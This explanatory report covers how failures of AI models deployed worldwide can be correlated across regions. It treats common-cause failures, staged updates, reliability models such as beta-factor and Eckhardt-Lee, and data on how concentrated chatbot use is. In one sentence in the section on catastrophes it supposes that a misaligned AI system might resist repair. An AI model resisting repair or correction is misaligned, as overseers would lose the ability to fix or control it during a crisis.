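# Correlated and independent failure across regions in globally deployed AI systems

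## What does it mean for AI failures to be correlated or independent across regions?

A few companies now supply AI systems to much of the world, often the same system to every country. When such a system fails, the failure may stay in one place, leaving other countries able to function and send help, or it may occur in many places at once. Failures are *independent* if a failure in one place doesn't change the chance of failure elsewhere, and *correlated* if they occur together more often than independence would predict. The distinction matters most for catastrophes, because a country that has lost its power grid or hospitals needs help from others that can still provide it.

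On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from the firefighting, but only localised disruption, whereas earlier software faults at Amazon had caused outages around the world. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, nevertheless describes significant disruption to financial, business and consumer services in the Emirates and the wider area. Amazon could still advise its customers to move their work to data centres elsewhere, and that advice would have held even if the drones had destroyed the buildings. If a company instead sent out a faulty update to an AI model that banks and hospitals everywhere use, and every country received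 it within minutes, a customer who moved to another data centre would find the same faulty model running there.

### Models, copies and regions

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its *weights*, a very large set of numbers fixed by training on data. Anyone who has the weights can load them onto many machines, each of which then runs a *copy* of the model. Thousands of copies in dozens of countries may have identical weights. The *provider* is the company that runs the copies and sells access to them. Providers often *update* their models, either by replacing the weights or by changing only the standing instructions, filters and ordinary software around them. A fault in any of these can reach every user. An *AI agent* is a model that can act over many steps with little supervision, for example by running programs, sending messages or placing orders.

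A *region* is a country or group of countries with its own institutions and infrastructure, able in principle to act when others cannot. Cloud companies use the word for a cluster of data centres that they run as one unit, which this report calls a *cloud region*. According to Chan, Amazon has 39 cloud regions, each split into at least three separate zones within 100 kilometres of each other. A large region may contain a dozen cloud regions, while a small one may have none. A hospital that rents capacity in two cloud regions is protected against a fire in one of them, but not against a bad update if both run the same model.

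Whether failures count as correlated also depends on how one defines a region. On 1 March, a single campaign of attack caused failures in both the Emirates and Bahrain. These were correlated failures if each country counts as a region, but one regional failure if the whole Gulf does. Calling a failure "regional" therefore means little without specifying which places could have acted independently of the others.

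### Common cause, spread and coincidence

Suppose banks in Europe, East Asia and South America all stop clearing payments on the same day because the AI models that screen transactions for fraud are rejecting nearly all of them. This could have happened in at least three ways, which need different fixes.

The failures may have a *common cause*: a single fault, update, decision or event that directly makes several regions fail. Suppose the provider released a faulty update that morning and all three regions installed it. Sending the update to one region first would have helped, as would using an unrelated model at some of the banks. Cutting the links between European and Asian banks would not have helped, because neither group passed anything harmful to the other.

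The failure may also have *spread* from one region to another. Suppose only the European model malfunctioned, and it put several large clearing banks on a shared list of suspected fraudsters. Banks in the other regions imported that list automatically, so their own models, which were working correctly, began to refuse every payment that passed through those clearing banks. Using a greater variety of models would have done little to prevent this. The banks needed a check on what they imported, or a quick way to stop importing it.

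The remaining possibility is *coincidence*, in which independent failures happen at the same time. For example, an engineer in Frankfurt might have typed a wrong threshold, an identity database in Seoul might have gone down, and a bank consortium in São Paulo might have trained its model on mislabelled data. These failures have no shared element to remove, so the remedies are spare capacity, staff who can screen payments by hand, and more regions. If failures are independent, each additional region makes it less likely that all regions will fail at once.

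Investigators can tell the cases apart by asking whether East Asia would have failed if Europe had not. If the failure spread from Europe, East Asia would not have failed. If East Asia would have failed anyway, the next question is whether any single act would have prevented both failures. Withdrawing the update would have done so, but no single act would have prevented both the wrong threshold and the broken database.

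Statistics on joint failures alone cannot distinguish a common cause from spread between regions, because both produce correlation. The remedies can also conflict. A provider that sends a security fix to every customer within an hour may stop a spreading attack, but if the fix is faulty, the rapid rollout makes it a common cause of failure across regions.

Much of this vocabulary comes from nuclear engineering, where duplicate safety computers back each other up, but engineers there don't use it uniformly. Garcia, in *Nuclear Energy Agency’s Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, defines common cause failure as the failure of two or more systems from a single event or cause, and his examples include corrupted data that passes from one faulty channel to the next. *Protecting against Common Cause Failures in Digital I&C Systems* (2009), an International Atomic Energy Agency report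 on reactors' instrumentation and control computers, treats such propagation separately. For regions, the narrower usage, which excludes propagation, seems better because the main protection Garcia names against shared faults, diversity of design, does not stop a sound system from acting on bad data. Researchers on global crises draw a similar line. PreventionWeb's *Covid-19, climate change, armed conflicts* distinguishes "common stresses", such as an ageing population that burdens both health care and the economy, from "domino effects", in which a crisis in one system triggers a crisis in another.

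Real failures can combine the routes. A computer worm that copies itself from region to region is a case of spread, but it gets far only if the regions run software with the same flaw.

### Latent defects and triggers

A flaw of that kind is a *latent defect*. Every copy of the system has it, but it does harm only when a *trigger* sets it off. The trigger can be an input, a date, an event or a change. The IAEA's account of common cause failure requires both a fault present in several components and an event that activates it in them. Conventional software does not wear out, and identical modules that receive identical inputs can be expected to respond identically. Copies of an AI model are less uniform, since providers usually allow some randomness in their outputs. Two copies therefore differ mostly in what happens to them.

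The triggers the IAEA lists include human actions, untested combinations of inputs, outside events such as floods and power surges, and calendar events such as 29 February and the switch to or from daylight saving time. A flaw present in every region causes failures only where and when its trigger occurs. A flaw in the handling of leap days would cause failures in every region within about a day. A flaw in the handling of clock changes would cause failures in Europe and North America in different weeks, and none in Japan, which does not change its clocks.

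An AI model deployed worldwide could have a defect that is triggered in only one region. Suppose a model that reads prescriptions confuses two dose units when a form prints the unit before the number, and only one country prints its forms that way. Patients there are harmed, while hospitals elsewhere run the same weights for years without noticing a problem. The other regions are not safe, because their copies of the model have the same defect and they become exposed as soon as they adopt the form. But the harm in the first country gives them a warning, which they would not get if the trigger were worldwide.

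Since designers can hardly prove that a complex system contains no latent faults, the IAEA recommends also addressing the triggers. One of its examples is a rule against staff changing settings in several duplicate channels at the same time. A *staged update* applies much the same idea to regions by going to a few first and to the rest only if no fault appears.

The Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses Report* (2025) finds that the triggers of crises are largely unpredictable in time and place, while the stresses that make systems vulnerable build slowly over wide areas, so researchers can track them. This applies only partly to AI failures, because a software defect may be invisible until the day it does harm, but researchers can still track who depends on what.

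A *monoculture* is a population of users or institutions that all depend on the same system or on closely related ones, and it determines how far a single defect extends. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large models trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks, raised the concern that if one such model serves several critical functions, a weakness in it could disable those functions and their failsafes together. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underpin applications in health care, finance and education that affect billions of people, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that many AI agents will probably run on a few similar models, because the cost of building leading models keeps the number of developers small.

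The definition includes "close relatives" because a different brand name is weak evidence of a different system. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews research that found models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Counting providers may therefore overstate how varied a region's systems are.

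### Timing, extent and recovery

Discussions of "global failure" often conflate three separate questions: whether regions fail at the same time, whether all of them eventually fail, and whether any can recover. For example, all regions may eventually fail, but at different times.

The IAEA counts failures as concurrent if the interval between them is too short for repair or recovery. By this definition, a payment system failure in Europe on the 1st of the month and one in East Asia on the 8th are concurrent if Europe takes ten days to recover, but not if it takes an hour. Faster recovery therefore reduces the number of regions that are down at the same time, even if it doesn't prevent any failures.

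The harm from failures across regions depends on how quickly each region recovers as well as on when each one fails. Suppose a defect with local triggers brings down every region in turn over two years. If each region recovers before the next one fails, there is always a working region able to help. If none recovers, every region is eventually down, even though no two failed in the same month. An update that stops every region at once, but that the provider withdraws an hour later, is for most purposes a nuisance.

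It is also hard to tell when some failures happened. The IAEA distinguishes failures that change a system's outputs, which operators can notice, from those that don't and stay hidden until the system is tested or needed in an emergency. Backup systems in several regions could stop working months apart without anyone noticing, then all be found broken in the same week.

*Recovery* means the restoration of essential functions, by the region itself or with help from regions that did not fail. The survival of one region does not guarantee recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a society may keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to mobilise them, and that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications or institutions. In a monoculture, a region that is still working may also have to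 switch off its copies of the model, because they have the same defect, just when other regions need its help.

Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that an intervention can reduce overall risk while making the remaining catastrophes look less recoverable on average. This happens if it mainly prevents catastrophes from which people would have recovered anyway. Similarly, if governments become good at preventing local failures, a larger share of the remaining failures will be worldwide. That share alone would be a misleading measure of whether the world had become safer.

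### Catastrophes and the evidence from lesser failures

A failure is *catastrophic* for a region if it removes essential functions such as food supply, power, medical care or public order on a scale that kills many people or leaves institutions unable to govern. It is a global catastrophe if this happens across most of the world. A one-day chatbot outage meets neither definition, even if it affects every country.

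Catastrophe is also distinct from permanent loss. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve the word "existential" for human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and the permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course, so a global catastrophe followed by recovery does not qualify. Humans might also lose influence permanently without an acute disaster, as institutions hand over one decision after another. In that case, timing would matter little, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on whether some region could still reverse the arrangement.

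No AI failure has yet been a global catastrophe. The existing evidence comes from outages, faulty updates and similar events, and it applies only in part to such a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence on the initial failure, its propagation, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of any way to recover. An outage that reaches dozens of countries is good evidence of how far a failure can spread, but poor evidence about recovery, because the engineers who end an ordinary outage have electricity, telephones and food while they work. A *misaligned* AI system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might also conceivably resist repair, which an accidental fault does not do.

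Failure frequencies carry over even less well. The IAEA considers failure statistics of little use for the software in nuclear safety systems. Those systems seldom have to act and very rarely fail when they do, so little data accumulates, and software failures depend on a particular trigger reaching a particular defect rather than on random wear. The IAEA cites guidance that, even for software built to the highest standard, about one failure in 10,000 demands may be the best reliability anyone should claim. There are no worldwide catastrophic AI failures to count. Their absence is consistent with a low risk, but equally consistent with a defect whose trigger has not yet occurred.

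The record is more useful for studying mechanisms, such as how fast an update reached each region, which supposedly separate services shared a component, and whether anyone caught the fault before it reached every region. If a single update has stopped payments on several continents for an hour, we know that such an outage is possible. We don't know whether payments could stay down for a month, because that depends on the backups and on who could still make repairs, and an hour's outage tests neither.

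## How can the chance that every region fails be calculated?

Suppose that each of five regions has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and that a failed region stays down until the year ends, so failures in the same year overlap. The 10% figure is illustrative. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is the product of their separate chances, 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one year in 100,000. A sixth region would lower the chance to one in a million. With five regions, the expected number of failures is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year, and about 41% of years have at least one.

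Multiplying the regions' individual failure probabilities gives a very small chance of total failure, but the result is valid only if the regions fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the same arithmetic for techniques meant to keep AI systems safe. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together with probability one in ten billion if they are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 would be better than all ten. Real regions presumably lie between these extremes, and reliability engineers have several models for estimating where.

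### A fixed share from a common cause

The simplest of these is the *beta-factor model*, which engineers developed for duplicate equipment such as pumps and valves. It splits each component's total failure probability Q into two parts. A share β (beta) comes from common causes that make every component in the group fail, and the rest comes from faults of the component's own. For n components,

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

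With five regions, Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.01 + 0.09⁵, or about 0.010006. All five regions therefore fail together about one year in a hundred, a thousand times more often than under independence. Each region still fails one year in ten, so the expected number of regional failures is still 0.5 a year, and a regulator who tracked only that average could not tell the two situations apart. The chance of at least one failure drops from 41% to about 39%, because some failures that would have occurred in different years now occur in the same one.

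Nearly all of the 0.010006 comes from the first term, βQ, which does not depend on the number of regions, n. Ten regions would therefore do almost no better than five. Adding regions cannot bring the probability below βQ. Reducing it further requires making common causes rarer or preventing them from reaching every region, which is the purpose of staged updates.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites values of β between 0.07 and 0.4 as the range for which some data exist. In the five-region example, these would put the chance of total failure between 0.7% and 4%. However, the values describe redundant hardware, and β for an AI model deployed worldwide could fall above or below this range. The paper also repeats a calculation for a system that needs two of its three components to work and must fail less than once in a thousand demands. Each component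 could fail 18 times in a thousand demands if failures were independent, but only five times with realistic common causes.

Littlewood doubts that β stays constant as components improve, because better engineering may remove local faults but not shared ones. Suppose our regions halve their failure rate to 5% by fixing only their own faults. If failures were independent, the chance that every region fails would drop 32-fold. But the common cause still occurs one year in a hundred, so that chance barely changes, and β doubles to 0.2. Littlewood found little hard evidence on how often β rises this way. Because it can, a drop in regional failures is only weak evidence that the risk of global failure has fallen.

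The model is pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group. Records from nuclear plants contradict this assumption, according to *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989), a manual that the engineering firm Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick prepared for the US nuclear regulator. The manual describes the beta-factor model as only slightly conservative for up to three or four components in some cases, and generally conservative for larger groups, which would include a system with five regions.

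One remedy in the manual is the *multiple Greek letter model*, which adds a parameter for each further component that a cause may reach. β is now the chance that the cause of one region's failure also strikes at least one other. If it does, γ is the chance that it also strikes a third region. δ is the chance that a cause that strikes three regions also strikes a fourth, and ε is the chance that one that strikes four also strikes the fifth. The probability that a common cause reaches all five regions is then βγδεQ. If β is 0.1 as before and the other three parameters are each 0.5, this is 0.00125, an eighth of the beta-factor figure. Setting γ, δ and ε to 1 restores the beta-factor model. δ and ε are hard to estimate because that requires a record of failures that reached three or four regions, and such failures are rare.

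Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick reserve these models for failures with a shared root cause. When a failure spreads from one component to another, they expect the analyst to map the connection explicitly.

### Why separately built systems fail together

A region's operators might hope to avoid common causes of failure by running an AI model that a separate team built from scratch. For the same reason, software engineers in the 1970s and 1980s proposed having several teams write the same flight-control program without talking to one another. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, by the NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee (1985), explains why this gives less protection than multiplying the programs' failure probabilities suggests.

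Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x), the difficulty of an input x, be the proportion of all the systems developers might have built that would fail on x. Suppose two of these systems are chosen independently at random, which is a strong form of the assumption that their teams had no contact. On any particular input x, their failures are then independent, so the chance that both fail is θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

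But nobody knows in advance which input will come next. To get the chance that both systems fail in use, one has to average θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, and it can't be negative.

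Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all systems fail on each hard input, and no system fails on the rest. A system chosen at random fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of inputs. If failures were independent, two such systems would both fail on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times more. This is because any input on which the first system fails must be hard, so the second fails on it with probability 1/2 instead of 1/200. The gap is much wider for five systems, which all fail on 0.01 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.0003, of inputs, compared with about three in a trillion if failures were independent.

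Separately built systems therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. The departure from independence depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, not on the overall failure rate. For example, suppose two coins each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, the chance of two tails is 0.26 rather than 0.25, so the coins are very nearly independent even though they "fail" half the time. Very reliable systems can be much further from independence. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 98.98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. Five programs voting by majority then fail about a hundred times less often than one program, whereas if they failed independently,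 they would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Eckhardt and Lee assumed these difficulty figures for illustration, since there was little evidence from which to estimate real ones.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program through a million test cases. Simultaneous failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Groups of three versions that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions, but some groups were less reliable than some single versions. This exposes a limit of the theory. Its probabilities are averages over all the systems that developers might have built, whereas a government has to rely on the two or three that exist.

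The Eckhardt-Lee formula also assumes that both systems face the same input, so across regions it applies to worldwide triggers. The assumption is natural for two computers on one aircraft but much less so for regions. For the banks that screen payments with AI models, the variance term applies in full if a new kind of fraud appears everywhere in the same week and most developers' models handle it badly. If each region instead faces its own local frauds, chosen independently of the others', a hard week in Europe doesn't change the chance of one in East Asia, and the chance that two separately built models both fail is again the squared mean.

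Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that inputs and programs play symmetrical roles in the mathematics. The reasoning for two programs given one input of unknown difficulty therefore also applies to one program of unknown quality given two separate inputs, as when copies of one model run in different regions. A failure on the first input suggests a bad program, which makes a failure on the second more likely. Suppose one release in ten of an AI model is flawed, that a flawed release makes each region fail with probability one half, and that a sound release never does. Each region fails with probability 0.05. Two regions that share the release both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, ten times what independence predicts, and all five fail with probability of about 0.003. These failures are correlated because the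 regions share a release, even though no worldwide trigger links the inputs they receive.

### Building systems to fail differently

In Eckhardt and Lee's model the teams are separate, but nothing pushes them towards different methods. Littlewood and Miller asked what happens if something does. One team might have to use method A and another method B, with different programming languages, say, or different ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, because what defeats most A systems may give B systems no trouble. The chance that one of each fails on the same input becomes

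P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, and then the pair fails together less often than two independent systems would.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose 1% of inputs are hard for A systems and 1% are hard for B systems. Half the systems of each kind fail on each of their hard inputs, and none fail elsewhere. If the two sets of hard inputs are the same, an A system and a B system both fail on 0.0025 of inputs on average, which is the Eckhardt-Lee figure. If half of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, both fail on 0.00125. If the sets don't overlap, the two never fail together, and the covariance is −0.000025. Matching independence therefore requires very little overlap, with only 1% of A's hard inputs also hard for B. If the overlap is smaller still, joint failure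 is less likely than it would be under independence.

Littlewood and colleagues conclude that negative covariance is possible but that nobody could currently justify assuming it in a real application. The one negative case they mention came from a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors, and establishing it took samples of 13 and 29 programs. AI models from different providers are known to share wrong answers, which suggests that their covariance is positive, though its size has to be measured.

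Mixing system types can reduce joint failures even when the covariance is positive. If A and B systems are equally reliable on average, a mixed pair does at least as well as a pair built the same way. But suppose, in the example, that B systems are less reliable, failing on 60% of A's hard inputs and on many others. An A system and a B system then fail together on 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.003 of inputs, which is worse than the 0.0025 for two A systems. A region that adopts an inferior model for the sake of variety could therefore increase the chance that every region fails together.

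Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide a limited number of methods among systems when only one system needs to survive. With five systems and three equally good methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. This preference for an even split is intuitive, but the same intuition fails for systems that decide by majority vote, where mixing methods can make failure more likely.

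### The effective number of regions

People who want one figure for all this often turn to the *pairwise correlation*, written r. For two regions that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) = p² + r × p(1 − p).

The regions fail independently when r = 0 and always fail together when r = 1. If p and r are both 0.1, the chance that both regions fail is 0.01 + 0.009 = 0.019. If one region fails, the chance that the other also fails is therefore 19% instead of 10%.

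From r one can compute an *effective number* of independent systems,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If regions' failures are correlated, the proportion of regions that fail varies more from year to year. The effective number of regions, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), is the number of independent regions whose proportion would vary as much as that of n regions with correlation r. Five regions count as 5/1.4, or about 3.6, independent regions if r = 0.1, and as about 1.7 if r = 0.5. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a hundred regions count as fewer than ten.

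The figure of 3.6 is a fair guide to how much the yearly number of failures will fluctuate, but a poor guide to the chance that all regions fail. The formula matches only the variance, and many different patterns of failure have the same variance. Raising 0.1 to the power 3.6, which gives about 0.0003, is therefore not a reliable way to calculate that chance. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how software versions fail together.

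### Equal correlation, unequal risk of total failure

In a model that Littlewood credits to an engineer named Hughes, identical pumps operate in an environment that may be more or less stressful. Given the environment, the pumps fail independently, but a stressful one raises the chance of failure for all of them. Two extreme cases have the same average chance of failure, 10% per pump. In the first, the chance is 10% in every environment, and two pumps both fail with probability 0.01. In the second, one environment in ten destroys every pump and the others destroy none, so both fail with probability 0.1 and the second pump adds no protection.

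For regions, let the environment be the year, and let P be each region's chance of failing in that year. The probability that two given regions both fail is E[P²], the average of P² over years, and the probability that all five fail is E[P⁵]. The pairwise correlation determines E[P²] but not E[P⁵].

Two models with the same failure rate and pairwise correlation can give very different probabilities that every region fails. In the *common-shock model*, a single event occasionally makes every region fail, and at all other times the regions fail independently. To give a failure rate of p = 0.1 and a pairwise correlation of r = 0.1, the shock must occur in about 1.1% of years, and each region must fail in 9% of the remaining years. This is the beta-factor model again, with β at about 0.11. The probability that all five regions fail is 0.011.

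In the *beta-binomial model*, P can take any value between 0 and 1 and varies from year to year according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves unrelated to the β of the beta-factor model. For p = 0.1 and r = 0.1, the distribution's two parameters are 0.9 and 8.1. The first region fails with probability 10%. If every earlier region has failed, the second fails with probability 19%, the third with 26%, the fourth with 33% and the fifth with 38%. The probabilities rise because each failure is further evidence of a bad year. The chance that all five fail is the product of these probabilities, 0.0006.

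| Regions that fail in a year | Independent | Common shock | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 61.7% | 64.7% |
| 1 | 32.8% | 30.5% | 24.1% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 6.0% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.81% | 0.60% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.045% | 0.030% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.1% | 0.061% |

Failure of all five regions is eighteen times as likely in the common-shock model as in the beta-binomial model, but years with three or four failures are less than a quarter as likely. If at least three regions have failed, the chance that all five have is 64% in the common-shock model and 2% in the beta-binomial model. This difference matters for recovery, which may depend on a single region still being able to send help.

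If the regions are alike and fail independently once the year's conditions are fixed, a failure rate of 0.1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.1 allow any chance of total failure from about 0.00013 to 0.011. The common-shock model gives the highest value. The lowest comes from a model in which about half of all years are safe and each region has a 19% chance of failing in the others. A cautious estimate based only on the failure rate and correlation would therefore use the common-shock model.

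Whether a common shock or the beta-binomial is more realistic depends on the mechanism. A faulty update that every region installs within the hour looks like a common shock, while a year of heavy cyberattacks, which strains every region but overwhelms only some, looks more like the beta-binomial. Both could operate at once. Nuclear engineers' *binomial failure rate model* originally included only the milder kind, with shocks that gave each component a separate, fixed chance of failing. Pickard, Lowe, and Garrick report that it tended to underestimate failures of many components at once, so its users added "lethal" shocks that disable everything. These can account for most of the total risk. If a shock comes one year in ten and gives each of five regions a separate one-half chance of failing, all five fail in 0.3% of years. Adding a lethal shock once a century raises the total to about 1.3%.

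More elaborate models don't remove the difficulty when data are scarce. Kelly and Hemphill compared several estimation methods on simulated data as sparse as real nuclear plant records. The binomial failure rate estimators did best when common cause failures were extremely unlikely, but they could underestimate the risk if failures didn't follow the pattern the model assumed. The beta-factor method tended to overestimate the risk.

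### How much a clean record can settle

Sixty years without a total failure would be only weak evidence for choosing between the two models. The milder beta-binomial model gives that outcome a probability of 96%, and the common-shock model gives it 52%. The outcome is less than twice as likely under the beta-binomial model, so it should hardly change the mind of anyone who had a good reason to expect common shocks.

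Near misses would be more informative. Over the same sixty years, the beta-binomial model predicts one or two years with three or four regions down, while the common-shock model predicts fewer than one. Investigators trying to tell which model fits better therefore have good reason to record how many regions each incident reached, not just whether it was global. Even so, a run of partial failures doesn't rule out the possibility of a shock that takes down every region but hasn't happened yet.

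Incidents accumulate faster than years, so another approach is to estimate the share of incidents that reach every region. Suppose investigators have examined 60 incidents and none was global. The true share, s, might still be above zero. The chance of seeing no global incident among 60 is (1 − s)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when s is about 0.049. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only shares above roughly 5%. The *rule of three* gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, about 3/n after n incidents with no case of the kind being counted. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

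A limit of 5% is not very reassuring, because with one incident a month it could still mean a global one about every twenty months. Lowering the limit to 1% would require 300 incidents without a global one, and lowering it to 0.1% would require 3,000.

The rule of three also assumes that the incidents are independent and that future ones will resemble them. Five outages caused by the same bad configuration file count as closer to one. Incidents from when each region ran its own systems are a poor guide to s after most regions have moved to the same AI model, because the move itself changes s. The count then restarts from zero, and the rule gives no useful limit until new incidents have accumulated.

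## Does the same AI model fail in the same way everywhere?

If every region moves to the same AI model, a larger share of incidents may reach all of them, but how much larger depends on where the faults arise. A chatbot or a fraud-screening service has many parts besides the model. Some are identical worldwide, while others differ between countries or even data centres. A fault directly affects several regions only if they share the faulty part.

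### What regions share and what differs

The weights are the most obvious shared part. The provider also adds *standing instructions*, a text placed before every conversation that sets the model's manner and limits. Separate programs called *safety filters* screen requests and replies. Login systems check who the user is, and routing systems choose the machines that process the request.

| Part or condition | Who has it in common | Reach of a fault |
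|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everyone on the same version | The defect is global, but it does harm only where its trigger occurs |
| Standing instructions | Usually everyone on the same product | Global |
| Safety filters | Everyone, apart from rules for particular countries | Global in the common filter, regional in a country's own rules |
| Login and routing | Everyone whose requests pass through them | Global if one system serves the world |
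| Computing sites | The regions that each site serves | Regional, unless one site serves several regions |
| Hardware | Users whose requests reach the same type of chip | Partial, and seldom along national borders |
| Language | Its speakers, in any country | Regional for Korean, several continents for Spanish |
| Local data | One region or institution | Regional |
| Physical surroundings | One place | Regional |
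| Law | One jurisdiction | Regional |
| Date of update | Regions that already have the update | Regional at first, global once the rollout is complete |

Faults with the same reach can differ in how soon anyone notices them and how quickly the provider can fix them. If a worldwide login system fails, users get no answer and the provider knows within minutes. If a safety filter stops blocking anything, the service seems to work normally, and every region could go unprotected for weeks. A bad edit to the standing instructions reaches everyone quickly, but the provider can also reverse it quickly by restoring the old text.

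Institutions that download a model's weights and run them on their own machines share fewer components with the model's other users. They don't depend on the developer's login system, and they update when they choose. But they still get any hidden defect in the weights, and the developer can't withdraw a faulty version from their machines. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), one compensating benefit is that many more people can look for flaws in a model whose weights are public.

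### How concentrated use is

The latest worldwide figures are in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's compilation of estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb. Among seven large chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT received 56.6% of web visits in October 2026, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%. Two of these visits picked at random have about a 40% chance of being to the same chatbot. Use was more concentrated in May 2025, when ChatGPT had 79%.

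Momentic's figures by country are for September 2026. ChatGPT led in 16 of the 18 countries listed, and it also led in the United States. Eight of the 18 show the range:

| Country | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 65.1% | 26.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| China | 17.7% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 73.2% |
| India | 64.1% | 20.2% | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| Indonesia | 49.4% | 34.8% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
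| Italy | 43.5% | 44.8% | 7.8% | 1.2% |
| Japan | 55.6% | 35.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Russia | 43.6% | 13.7% | 4.5% | 32.1% |
| United Kingdom | 68.2% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 1.0% |

The row for China overstates DeepSeek's position because the seven chatbots don't include domestic rivals such as Doubao, which Momentic describes as larger there. Even so, the row suggests that a fault in one American company's service wouldn't affect most Chinese users.

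Use of Chinese models outside China varies widely by country. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, estimate that American models received about 93% of visits worldwide in August 2025. Chinese models received more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11, with the largest gains in developing countries and countries with close ties to China. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) puts DeepSeek's share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and estimates that its use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and American services face restrictions in some of these markets.

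Software developers choose differently from the public. *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026) reports that five of the nine most used models in one week of March 2026 were Chinese on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. South China Morning Post's *China's open-source models make up 30% of global AI usage* (2025) also draws on OpenRouter's data, so "global usage" in both cases means use by one platform's customers.

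These shares depend heavily on what analysts count. For April 2026, Similarweb's data give ChatGPT 54.7% of visits, while Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) gives it 76.85% because Statcounter counts the visitors that chatbots send to other websites. An OECD analysis of 37 countries, *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), finds that nearly all users of chatbot websites in those countries use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Web traffic data also exclude AI built into other software, according to the analysis. That omission matters greatly when assessing catastrophic failures, because a hospital or grid operator is likely to use a model through software it has bought, and website visits would not reveal that dependence.

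Countries also differ in how much they use AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used it in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. A failure that hits every country at once could therefore disrupt most workplaces in one country and few in another.

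### The argument about single points of failure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes reliance on a few models as a source of single points of failure. If one model powers many applications, a fault in it can reach all of them and harm several sectors at once. Bengio and colleagues add that developers and regulators can't easily see everything that depends on a given model, which makes thorough testing before release very difficult. Repairs after release disrupt the services that rely on the model.

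The passage describes no incident in which this happened. Most of the works it cites appear to be conceptual: a philosophy article on arbitrary algorithmic decisions, an article on monoculture and social welfare, and a taxonomy of systemic risks. Others concern similarity between separately trained models. These works reasonably support the claim that shared faults can spread widely, but they give no estimate of how often a fault in one model reaches every user. Such an estimate would require cases in which the same model or design ran in many places, with a record of where it failed.

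### The same weights in different languages

Language is one reason the same weights can perform well in one country and badly in another. In Microsoft's comparison of three OpenAI models on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. GPT-3.5 ranked below the 5th percentile in Korean but at roughly the 70th to 80th in English. The English results come from other exams, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for the difference in exams to explain all of it. A school service built on GPT-3.5 could have worked tolerably in Britain while failing most of its users in Korea.

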